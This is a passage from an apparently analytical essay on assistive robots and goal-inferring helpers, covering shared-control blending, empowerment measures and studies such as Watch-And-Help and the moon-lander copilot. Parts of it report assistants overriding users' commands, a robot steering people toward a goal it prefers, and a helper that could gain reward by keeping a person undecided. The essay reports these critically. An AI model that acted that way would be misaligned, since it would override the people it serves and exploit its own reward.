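ΔV is the change in the total value of the goals the person completes, and ΔC is the change in what the person and the robot use to complete them, including effort and resources. Putting away the bowls raises C, while losing the tart lowers V. Patel and Chernova mention only the extra effort of undoing or redoing things when they describe how a robot can be ineffective, but the worst mistakes lower V.

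The length of the comparison also matters. If she really is making soup, pouring in the cream looks like good help until the next day, when she wants the cream for something else and it's gone. An experiment that ends when dinner is ready won't measure that loss.

### Helpers that fetch the wrong things

More realistic tests use simulated apartments. In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), a helper watched a simulated resident do a chore once and inferred the goal, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The two then worked towards the same goal in a different apartment, with a limit of 250 steps. The resident was a planning program that knew the goal and adjusted its plan after every step.

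The researchers also gave a capable helper random goals. It frequently undid what the resident had already done, and their goals conflicted in 40% of the tests, rising to 65% for putting away groceries and preparing a meal. A helper that acted at random made no significant difference compared with the resident working alone, and sometimes saved time by opening cupboards, which let the resident see inside. The capable helper did more harm because it could carry out its wrong goals.

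Even when the helpers inferred the resident's goal correctly, they sometimes blocked the resident's path, because they planned which objects to move but not exactly where to walk. They could also leave the resident with false beliefs about where objects are. If a helper moves a cup that the resident has already seen, the resident may make a wasted trip back for it.

One result in *Watch-And-Help* meets the standard that the grid experiment could not. In tests that combined two chores, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, the resident succeeded in 95.4% of cases alone but only 88.6% with the best helper, so failures more than doubled. The helper had inferred the goals itself, but less accurately than for single chores. It still produced an average speedup of 0.21, meaning that the resident alone needed 21% more steps. A household that judged the helper only by average speed would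 miss the increase in unfinished chores.

### Real people get out of the loop

The random-goal helper sometimes trapped the simulated resident in a loop. In one example, the helper's goal was to put a wine glass in the dishwasher, while the resident's was to put it on the dinner table. Each kept moving the glass back until time ran out. Unlike in the grid deadlock, the resident kept acting, and every correction was evidence that the helper had the wrong goal. The helper didn't use this evidence because it had fixed its guess before the work began.

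In a follow-up with 12 participants and 90 trials, the random-goal helper lowered the success rate less for real people than for the simulated resident. One participant left the wine glass until everything else was on the table. Simulated people who cannot change their approach can therefore make interference look worse than it would be in practice. The participant's approach worked partly because the trial ended as soon as every object was in place, whereas in a real home the helper could take the glass off the table again during dinner.

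The person in Du and colleagues' grid has no similar way around the problem, because the only goal is under a block. Someone in that position would probably tell the assistant to move the block, but the simulation gave them no way to do so.

### Guessing while the work is under way

Later helpers revise their guesses during the task. The helper in *NOPA*, by Puig and colleagues, tracks up to 20 possible goals and discards those that don't fit what the person does next. It can help before it knows the whole goal. For example, if it is confident that the person needs plates but doesn't know which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person instead of putting them on one of the tables. This saves time without committing the person to a particular table.

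*NOPA* also includes a helper loosely based on empowerment, which picks the step most often useful across goals drawn at random. This helper gave only a small speedup. In the grid, removing a block helps with most goals, but in an apartment there are hundreds of possible chores, and few steps are useful for all of them.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, used the same household test, and a grid in which a person brings together two of eight coloured objects. They changed only the source of the guesses and measured speed against a helper that stood still:

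| Source of the guesses | Speedup in the grid | Speedup in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Small language model (4 billion parameters) | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Small model after training to infer goals | 23.0% | 19.1% |

In the grid, the guesses from the two large commercial models changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and had picked nothing up by the time the task ended. The helper did no harm, partly because Zhang and colleagues had given it rules to yield to the person, keep paths clear and avoid deadlocks. Such rules can prevent much of the obstruction that bad guesses cause, but they do not make the guesses useful.

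Overconfidence made the assistant less helpful in the household. The speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the researchers trained the small model to give a single best guess instead of several with probabilities, and to 5.2% when they kept several guesses but removed a part of the training that rewarded the model for spreading its probability among them. In a trial with 12 people instead of simulated residents, the fully trained small model gave a speedup of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash gave 23.4%.

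These averages don't show how often the helper slowed someone down. An average gain of 19% can include many tasks that took longer than they would have without help. The 2.2% loss with random goals also looks small partly because mistakes in these apartments are easy to fix. "Preparing a meal" means putting food on a table or stove, and nobody cooks or eats it. If the helper puts the salmon in the wrong place, the person has to take some extra steps, but the salmon is still there to use, as it wouldn't be if the helper had cooked it for the wrong meal. The household experiments measure obstruction and wasted effort well, but they provide very little evidence about helpers using up what the person needs.

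Patel and Chernova raise a further problem with how researchers test helpers that predict people's routines. The tests often use recordings of people, or simulated people who do not react to the robot, so they leave out the work a robot creates, such as when someone has to put back a mug it took out too early. Patel and Chernova replaced the recording with a language model that adapts to what the robot does. The earlier methods then did much worse, and in some cases they created more work than they saved. However, the language model may not react as a real resident would.

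### What undoing can recover

A helper that finds it has fetched the wrong thing can put it back. The helper in *NOPA* does this because of how it scores each possible step:

value = w_r × p × steps saved − w_c × helper's own steps − w_m × added disorder

Here p is the estimated probability that the person needs the step. "Steps saved" is how much sooner the helper would finish the step than the person, or zero if the person would be faster. "Added disorder" is how much further the home would end up from its original state, and the three weights w set how much each term counts. Returning an unwanted fork saves the person no steps, but it makes the added disorder negative, which raises the score. In one test, the helper picked up a fork, inferred that the table already had enough, and put it back.

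When Puig and colleagues removed the disorder term, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, but the speedup fell only slightly. Undoing mistakes therefore kept the home tidier without saving much time. But the speedup was measured only until the chore was done, so it didn't include the time the resident would have needed to clear up afterwards. The helper also relies on the same uncertain guess when it puts things back as when it fetches them. If it wrongly concludes that the table has enough forks, it will take away one that the person needs.

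Undoing made a larger difference in *RoboThink* (2026), which studied robots that had started the wrong task because an instruction was mistaken or had changed. When someone corrected the robot ("the milk, not the butter"), it either began the new task from where it was or first retraced its movements. Two control programs fetched the right item in 71% and 47% of the tests without retracing, and in every test with it. In other tests, where someone had mixed up the names of two objects, retracing raised the success rate from 52% to 88%.

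Retracing helped these robots because it returned them to positions from which they had learned to do the new task. The person still had to notice the mistake and say so, and a robot that acts on inferred goals may get no such correction. Retracing worked less well when the robot waited until its monitoring program reported that it had gone off task. It also recovers only what a reversed movement can restore. A robot can return an unopened carton of cream to the shelf this way, but it cannot remove cream that it has already poured into soup.

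## Taking over the controls

In shared control, a mistaken assistant can cancel what the person is doing while they do it, whereas a mistaken helper in a kitchen leaves the cook's hands free. The person can usually see the mistake immediately, but whether they can correct it depends on how the device combines their commands with the assistant's.

### From joystick to motion

A robot arm may have seven joints, while the joystick that steers it has only two axes. Without assistance, a fixed rule turns each push of the joystick into a movement of some of the joints, and the user presses a button to switch to the others. With assistance, the assistant uses the push at each moment to update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, then works out how it would move the arm towards the most probable one. The device then has to turn the user's proposed movement and the assistant's into a single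 movement.

A common solution is policy blending, which takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × user + a × assistant

Here u is the movement the device makes. The weight a is the assistant's share of control, from 0 (the user steers alone) to 1 (the user has no influence), and it usually rises with the assistant's confidence in its prediction.

Suppose the user commands +1, full speed to the right, and the assistant commands −1. If a is 0.7, then u = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so the device moves left at 40% of full speed. The user can't push harder to overcome this, because the joystick is already as far right as it will go.

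When both commands are at full strength, the assistant wins if a is above 0.5. A gentler push loses sooner. If the user pushes with strength h against an assistant at full strength, the device moves the wrong way once

a > h / (1 + h)

For a user who manages only 0.4 of a full push, that happens when a reaches about 0.29. A designer could cap a at 0.4 so that the user can always override the robot, but this works only for people who can push with at least two-thirds of full strength, and many people who need a robot arm cannot.

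The way an assistant measures its confidence can make matters worse. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, describe a measure from earlier blending experiments that depends only on distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is 10 cm, the assistant's share of control, a, equals its confidence, and the user is reaching past a cup for a bottle behind it. The assistant has predicted the cup. When the hand is 3 cm past the cup, a is 0.7 and the hand moves back towards the cup at 0.4 of full speed, although the user is pushing away from it. At 2 cm from the cup, a is 0.8 and the speed is 0.6 of full speed. The assistant's share of control grows as it pulls the hand back towards the cup, and the user can reach the bottle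 only by steering well clear of the cup.

### Forceful and cautious help

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) studied what users consider a good division of control. Participants steered a robot to grasp objects on a table. The robot's assistance was either aggressive, adding a lot to the user's command even when the robot was unsure of the goal, or timid, adding little even when it was confident. The study also varied the task's difficulty and whether the robot's prediction was right.

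Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether people prefer more automation or less. According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, a short paper on the same work, differences in the tasks and in the quality of the predictions could explain the conflict. Users preferred aggressive help on tasks that were very hard to complete by direct control, and timid help when the robot predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks, some users liked being slightly faster, while others wanted to stay in control of the robot's movements.

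These preferences are sensible, but a robot cannot simply follow them, because it cannot detect when its prediction is wrong. It can only use its confidence, and the assistant in the storeroom assigned 98.5% probability to the wrong shelf. The difficulty of the task is easier to observe, but a user who struggles with the controls probably also gives the robot poorer evidence about the goal. The robot may therefore be most likely to force people toward the wrong goal when they most want forceful help.

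Blending is also harder to justify than it looks. Suppose the user can manage only +0.5 towards their goal, while the assistant commands +1 if its prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, the average speed towards the goal is

(1 − a) × 0.5 + a × (2p − 1)

For any given p, average speed either rises steadily with a or falls steadily. If average speed were all that mattered, the assistant should take over completely when p is above 75% and do nothing when it is below. An intermediate value of a makes sense only for other reasons. Being dragged backwards may be much worse than moving slowly, and a user who still has some control can show the assistant that it is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the division of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

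### Helping with every goal at once

An assistant that blends its commands with the user's according to its confidence in one goal does little until it has picked that goal. Javdani and colleagues wanted a robot that could help before then. For example, if three objects stand on a table in front of a robot arm, moving the arm forward is useful whichever one the user wants.

Ideally, the robot would plan for everything it might learn from the user's later commands, but that calculation is far too large to carry out. Hindsight optimization replaces it with a simpler one, in which the robot assumes that it will know the goal for certain after its next movement. For each possible movement m, it calculates

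cost(m) = Σ_g P(g) × cost_g(m)

P(g) is the current probability of goal g, and cost_g(m) is the total cost of making movement m now and then continuing to g in the best possible way. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest average cost over all the goals on its list, weighting each goal by its probability.

Suppose two cups stand 30 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. With distance as the cost, a movement of 1 cm has these effects:

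| Movement | Closer to left cup | Closer to right cup | Average, cups equally likely | Average, left cup 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.95 cm | 0.95 cm | 0.95 cm | 0.95 cm |
| Directly towards the left cup | 1.00 cm | 0.79 cm | 0.90 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Sideways to the left | 0.30 cm | −0.33 cm | −0.01 cm | 0.24 cm |

When the cups are equally likely, the best of these movements is straight ahead, which brings the hand almost as close to the correct cup as if the robot had known the goal. As the left cup becomes more likely, the best movement gradually turns towards it. The method still cannot account for a goal that is missing from its list.

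In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested in 2015, the robot's cost function also penalized departures from the user's command, using the squared difference between that command and the robot's own movement. But to keep the calculation simple, the robot assumed that the user would stop giving commands and let it finish the task. If the user let go of the joystick, the arm therefore kept moving to the position with the lowest average cost.

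Ten people, all with experience in robotics, tried hindsight optimization and a blending method. Each picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method, using one joystick for horizontal movement and another for height. With hindsight optimization, they were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods did not really differ.

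The researchers expected participants to prefer the faster method, hindsight optimization, but they did not. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, participants gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When they compared the two directly, with 1 meaning blending, 7 hindsight optimization and 4 no preference, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study does not show that people prefer blending. But participants noticed that hindsight optimization was clearly faster, and that was not enough to make them prefer it. One participant complained that the robot "did things that I was not expecting", and another came to like it slightly better with practice.

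Recordings of the commands suggest why opinions differed. One participant who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when necessary. This person never pushed the joystick in one of the three directions, because the robot was already moving that way towards every object. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal, and the participant's commands would sometimes have opposed that too. The robot was heading for the same object but by a different route, so better goal inference would not have ended this conflict. Completion times would not have revealed it either, because the participant was still faster than with blending.

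Nobody in the recorded trials steered without assistance, so the comparison cannot show whether either method interfered with people. The group's later feeding study found a similar trade-off between speed and the feeling of control, though the 2025 study of sense of agency suggests that designers can avoid much of that trade-off.

### A robot that holds out for a different goal

With blending and hindsight optimization, the robot may guess the user's goal wrongly, but it assumes the goal itself is a good one. People sometimes choose a bottle that is too heavy for the robot's arm, or a grip that will slip. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues built a robot that tries to steer the user towards a better goal.

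In their system, the robot decides every arm movement itself and treats the user's joystick commands only as information, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the user. To prevent this, the researchers penalized disagreement. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the user's, but loses up to 0.32 points for each step on which it appears to be heading for a different goal from the user. The extra point for the better goal therefore offsets about three steps at the full penalty. The robot also estimates how willing the user is to switch goals. It keeps going if the user starts to follow it and gives way if the user holds firm.

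The researchers asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table. After each person chose which bottle to take first, the researchers set the robot to treat the other one as better. In one group the robot always went for that bottle, in another it followed the user, and in the third it adapted as described above. Everyone did the task three times.

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people ended their last trial at the robot's bottle rather than the one they had chosen. With the robot that followed the user, 15 of 17 went to their own bottle every time. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always went to its own bottle, but not significantly more or less than the one that followed the user.

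Nikolaidis and colleagues present this as a success, and it would be one if the robot knew better. But the bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the robot's bottle was better only because the researchers had programmed it that way. A robot that was wrong about which bottle was better would have behaved the same way, and people would presumably have given in to it just as often. The researchers had also told participants that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their commands, which may have made giving in seem right. Since it hardly mattered which bottle went first, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would give in over something they cared about.

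In the researchers' simulations, even some users who never switched to the robot's goal ended up there. They had begun by steering straight ahead, which was consistent with both goals. By the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, it was already close to its own goal and continued towards it.

### When the joystick has no way back

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) uses "over-assistance" more narrowly, for assistance that holds the user at a probable but wrong goal. This can happen when the user changes their mind. In the paper's system, the assistant may also change what the joystick does.

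The system lets people control a complicated robot arm with a simple joystick. A program called a decoder learns from recordings of people guiding the arm through the task by hand, then turns each joystick command into a movement of the whole arm. The meaning of a command depends on the arm's position and on how confident the robot is about the goal. Suppose two coffee cups stand in front of the arm and the user can press only left or right. While the robot is unsure which cup the user wants, the commands choose between the left cup and the right cup. Once it is confident that the user wants the left cup, the same commands choose between gripping that cup from the top and from the side.

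This gives the user fine control with very few buttons, which is useful as long as the robot has inferred the correct goal. If the user then decides they want the right cup, pressing right only changes the grip. With ordinary blending, the user can at least command a movement away from the wrong goal, even if the assistant outweighs it. Here the user may have no such command, so capping the assistant's share of control would not help. The robot also updates its goal probabilities from the decoded movements. If none of these points to the right cup, the robot gets no evidence that the user has changed their mind.

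Jeon and colleagues prove a result that is reassuring when the robot is right and shows the trap when it is wrong. Suppose the user and the assistant have equal shares of control, and the assistant's pull towards each goal grows with the distance to it. The arm is then sure to get closer to a goal whenever

P × e > s + (1 − P) × r

P is the probability the robot assigns to that goal, e is the arm's distance from it, s is the strongest movement the user can command, and r is the distance to the farthest of the other goals. If the robot is certain of the goal, P is 1 and the condition becomes e > s. The arm therefore always ends up within a distance s of the goal, regardless of the user's skill. The same limit applies when the user no longer wants that goal. If s is 5 cm and the cups are 30 cm apart, the user cannot hold the arm more than 5 cm from the wrong cup. If the decoder allows only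 small adjustments of the grip, s is even smaller.

The researchers tested this with simulated users, who could press only left or right. Each user deliberately headed for the wrong cup for a set number of steps, then steered almost perfectly towards the correct one. The later the user switched, the more certain the robot had become that the wrong cup was the goal. With the standard decoder, users who switched late could not steer away from the wrong cup.

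Their remedy applies while the decoder is being trained. Training normally reduces the error between the decoder's movements and those in the recordings. The new version reduces

error² + λ × Σ_g p(g) log p(g)

In a given situation, p(g) measures the share of possible joystick commands that move the arm towards goal g. The sum is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the commands are spread over the goals. With two cups and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if every command leads to the same cup, 0.47 bits if the split is 90 to 10, and 1 bit if it is even. Training therefore favours decoders that keep some way of reaching each cup, even when the robot is confident about one of them. The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for this.

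With the entropy term, the simulated users could switch cups after the robot had become confident. It also let simulated beginners, who started with random commands and improved during the task, undo their early mistakes more quickly. The term has a drawback that Jeon and colleagues do not explore in detail. A joystick has a limited range of commands, so any command that leads to the other cup is no longer available for adjusting the grip. The term also needs a list of goals, so it cannot provide a way to reach a goal that is missing from the list.

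Removing the assistance altogether would also have slowed users down. In tests of the real arm with simulated users, clumsier users took 45% longer with the decoder alone than with assistance added, and even near-perfect users took 30% longer.

Ten people then used the real arm to prepare two dishes. They finished fastest with the decoder and assistance combined. One dish required moving a marshmallow between three plates, so assistance evidently does not prevent every change of goal. But the experiment did not compare decoders with and without the entropy term, and nobody had to change their mind after misleading the robot, so the evidence for the remedy comes only from simulated users. The participants were able-bodied students, and the researchers expect the people who would use such an arm to give noisier commands.

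### A copilot for the moon lander

In the moon-landing game, Du and colleagues tested an assistant that gets a reward for making the craft easier to control. The player must use a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two randomly placed flags. The attempt ends if the craft crashes or flies off the screen, or if time runs out. People find the game very difficult because the craft drifts and tips quickly and the controls are crude.

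A software copilot shares the controls. It observes the craft's position, speed and tilt, and whether its legs touch the ground, but not the flags. It also remembers the player's last 20 commands, which can help it infer where they want to land. The copilot estimates how well each of the six possible actions would turn out. It lets the player's action through unless the best alternative looks better by more than a set margin, in which case it replaces the player's action completely. It doesn't blend the two commands because actions such as "left thruster" and "right thruster" have no average.

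The researchers trained an ordinary copilot by trial and error, with a reward for landing between the flags. They trained another with the same reward plus a bonus based on empowerment. The bonus uses the easier-to-compute substitute for empowerment from the grid experiment. Here it measures the spread of the craft's final positions after 10 simulated random sequences of actions. The second copilot's reward still depends on landing in the right place, so its training includes some information about what the player wants, but it isn't given the location of the landing site.

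They first tested the copilots with simulated pilots. A program that could see the flags learned to land 58.2% of the time, and the researchers then spoiled its flying in four ways. These are the best landing rates for each pilot, averaged over ten repetitions of 100 attempts:

| Simulated pilot | Alone | With ordinary copilot | With bonus copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no actions | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
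| Repeats its previous action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Moves only sideways, never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus made the largest difference for the pilot that often took wrong actions, which had done worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. This is probably because wrong actions mislead a copilot that has to infer the pilot's destination, whereas a slow and steady craft gives the pilot time to recover from them. The bonus made almost no difference for the pilot that repeated itself, whose commands were late but eventually pointed to the right place.

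The comparison is slightly biased towards the bonus, because the researchers tried sizes from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the one that worked best, 0.001, while the ordinary copilot had no equivalent setting. This advantage is unlikely to account for a gap of 22 percentage points, but it could matter for the smaller differences.

Twenty people then played the game, after 25 practice attempts each. Both copilots had already trained with the simulated pilot that repeated its actions, and they kept learning while each person played 50 attempts with each copilot. The bonus was designed to be quick to compute partly to allow this learning during play, since a full calculation of empowerment would have been too slow. The researchers varied the order of the copilots and did not tell participants how they differed.

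People landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus, with standard deviations of 9 and 7 points. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001). In one recorded attempt, the ordinary copilot swung the craft left while the player was trying to go right. The copilot with the bonus mostly slowed the craft and kept it upright, though nobody had programmed it to, and this left the player more time to steer. But the researchers give no landing rate for people playing alone, so the ordinary copilot may have helped them, hindered them or made no difference.

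The survey results are less clear. Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Ordinary copilot | Bonus copilot | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls from me | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.95 | 3.15 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
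| The copilot did not provide enough assistance | 3.45 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot's actions made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The correction is needed because a survey with many questions will often produce a low p-value for one of them by chance. It multiplies each p-value by seven, the number of questions. After correction, only the statement about making the task easier shows a significant difference. The answers about control, overriding and excessive help all favour the bonus, but those differences could be due to chance. The correction is strict and the group of 20 people is small, so the study may have missed a real difference.

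Even with the bonus, players slightly agreed, with an average answer of 4.5, that the copilot overrode commands they wanted to give, although they landed about twice as often. They also commented that it made the craft more stable but left them with less control of the side thrusters. The most common answer about which copilot they preferred was the strongest possible preference for the one with the bonus, but the average was only 4.9, so some players must have preferred the ordinary one.

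The size of the bonus also mattered. As Du and colleagues increased it, the copilot concentrated more on keeping the craft stable. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override players who wanted to land and hover instead, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. The researchers could find a suitable size because they knew that every player wanted to land and could count the landings. A designer of an assistant whose users want different things would have no such count to go by.

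## Empowerment: helping without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues took empowerment from Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who proposed it in 2005 as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. In the four-doors example, empowerment was the logarithm of the number of places the person could reach. That shortcut works when every action has only one possible result, but it can be badly wrong when results are uncertain.

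### Control measured in bits

The empowerment of a person in state s is

E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions, and S_T is the state after the last of them. The designer chooses T, which sets how far ahead the measure looks. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state:

I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

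H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the final state before we know the person's actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. The distribution p(a | s) assigns a probability to every possible sequence of actions, and "max" means using the probabilities that make the mutual information largest. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the final state, the most information that this noisy channel can carry.

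Suppose someone in a hallway can press one of four buttons to open one of four rooms. If each button opens a different room and the person presses them equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which room will open. Knowing the button removes all of it, so the person has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons open the same room, there is no uncertainty to remove, and empowerment is 0. If every button opens one of the four rooms at random, with equal probability, knowing the button removes none of the 2 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is again 0.

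The table adds two more cases. In the last column, the assistant assumes that the person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms and presses the button that is best under that assumption.

| What the buttons do | Empowerment in bits | Log2 of the number of rooms that can open | Chance of opening the room they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each opens its own room | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| All open the same room | 0 | 0 | 25% |
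| Each opens a random room | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Two open one room, two open another | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each opens its own room 70% of the time, each other room 10% | 0.64 | 2 | 70% |

The maximum in the formula matters when some actions are more useful than others. Suppose one button always opens room A, another always opens room B, and two more open A or B at random. Pressing all four equally often gives 0.5 bits of mutual information. Pressing only the two reliable buttons, equally often, gives 1 bit, which is the maximum and therefore the person's empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, notes that the probabilities that give the maximum need not match how the agent behaves. Someone with four buttons that each reliably open a different room has 2 bits of empowerment, even if they have only ever pressed one.

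Du and colleagues' formula also assumes that the person fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so it can understate the person's control. If one of two doors unlocks at random, a person who can see which one will always get through, but a fixed plan will work only half the time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far.

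### Why more control should help

The case for helping someone without knowing their goal is that many different goals require the same things. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) supports this with a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a larger set that includes a counterpart of each of them. For most ways of assigning rewards to those futures, the second action is more likely to be the best. For example, if one corridor leads to a single room and another leads to three, and you know nothing about which room someone wants, the second corridor is more likely to lead to it.

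Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about a particular person. "Most ways of assigning rewards" also includes a great many that no human has ever held.

Even when every outcome is equally likely to be the goal, higher empowerment does not always give the person a better chance of reaching it. In the table, two reliable rooms give the person more empowerment than four buttons that work 70% of the time, but a lower chance of opening the room they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how closely the two measures agree in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions for the person and five possible outcomes, all of them candidate goals. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's average chance of reaching a goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put roughly four pairs of states out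 of five in the same order. Empowerment is therefore a useful but rough guide under these favourable conditions.

### Putting empowerment into the assistant's reward

In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton had already proposed that computer-controlled companions in games look after the player's empowerment. The companion's objective combined the player's empowerment, its own empowerment and its influence over the player. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested a similar combination as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but they used the human's influence over the robot instead of the robot's influence over the human. That seems better for an assistant, since a companion that seeks influence over a player could end up controlling them.

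Du and colleagues kept only the human's empowerment and added it to an ordinary reward:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp × E_human(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human. R_original covers things that do not depend on the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The weight c_emp ≥ 0 sets how much the human's empowerment counts.

In the four-doors example, suppose door B is open and the robot could also open C, which would take 0.2 in energy. The person's empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 1.58. If the reward counted for only one step, opening C would be worthwhile with a weight on empowerment above 0.34. But the door stays open, so the robot collects the extra reward at every later step, and over ten steps a weight above 0.034 is enough. The right weight therefore depends on how long the help lasts as well as how much energy it takes. A weight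 that is too large produces failures like the copilot that prevented people from landing.

### Exact values and shortcuts

For small problems with known probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment to any desired accuracy. It starts with every sequence of actions equally probable and calculates the average distribution of final states. It then raises the probability of sequences whose results differ most from that average, lowers the others, and repeats until the values settle. With two reliable buttons and two random ones, the probability of pressing a random one shrinks towards zero.

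Empowerment is difficult to compute because there are so many possible sequences of moves. A person with five possible moves at each step has nearly 10 million sequences of ten moves, and the assistant needs a separate calculation for every state it might bring about. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the procedure as requiring too much computation for a robot to use while it is operating.

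Du and colleagues avoided this in their grid by counting sampled final states, a method they took from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). In a grid where each move has only one possible result, the count gives the right answer if the sample is large enough. With buttons that open random rooms, it gives 2 bits, although the true value is 0. An assistant that relied on the count would have no reason to repair the buttons.

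Counting distinct final positions doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because two simulated flights almost never end in exactly the same place. Du and colleagues' moon-landing bonus therefore used the variance of the final positions, which measures how spread out they are. But a wide spread can come from very few options. Someone who can end up only at 0 or 10 metres along a corridor has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25, while someone who can reach every whole metre from 0 to 10 has 3.46 bits but a variance of only 10.

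Variance also counts accidental movement as control. If gusts of wind throw a craft about, its final positions vary widely even if its pilot can do nothing. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes noise is small and about the same everywhere. As a check, they compared it with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both were highest with the pendulum upright, and variance was comparatively low where the pendulum had too little energy to swing up. This is encouraging for balancing tasks such as flying a lander, but it is little evidence that variance would work for tasks in a kitchen.

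### Counting choices

A helper that can only watch someone may not know which actions are available to them, and cannot simulate what they might do. Franzmeyer and colleagues designed three measures that a helper can estimate by observing the person or program being helped, which they call the leader. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so unlikely states count for less. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is quick to compute but assumes that different actions lead to different states.

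These measures use the leader's actual behaviour rather than the best possible probabilities. With that behaviour in the empowerment formula, the result is

empowerment = entropic choice − H(S_{t+n} | A, s_t)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the state n steps later once the leader's actions are known. When actions have deterministic results, this term is zero and the two measures agree. With the random buttons, it is 2 bits, which cancels the 2 bits of entropic choice.

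On immediate choice, a leader who knows which room they want and always presses its button scores 0, while an undecided leader who is equally likely to press any of the four buttons scores 2 bits. A helper trained on this measure could therefore gain reward by creating situations in which the leader is undecided.

In practice, the helpers often did well. In one small grid, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch, and the leader had to go through it to reach an apple. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future did the right thing in both. But some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the dead end, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside it.

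Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method in these grids, with lookaheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at 3 steps and stayed out of the way only at 1, so none of the three settings worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the method's count may mix the helper's own options with the leader's. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging for a designer who has to choose one setting for a whole house.

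Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested immediate choice in a game where two players must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader, which was a program in every experiment, obtained 94.3% of the possible reward with a cooperative partner and 4.0% with one that moved at random. Its immediate choice was 55.3% of the maximum with the cooperative partner and 19.1% with the random one. A new helper, trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice, eventually did about as well as one trained to collect apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers learned to shield the leader from pursuers, and did better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because choice changes at every step, while the leader's main penalty comes only when a pursuer catches it.

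### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also measure control under the person's actual behaviour, but they keep the term that removes random results. They call their measure effective empowerment:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t × I(a_t^H; s⁺ | s_t)

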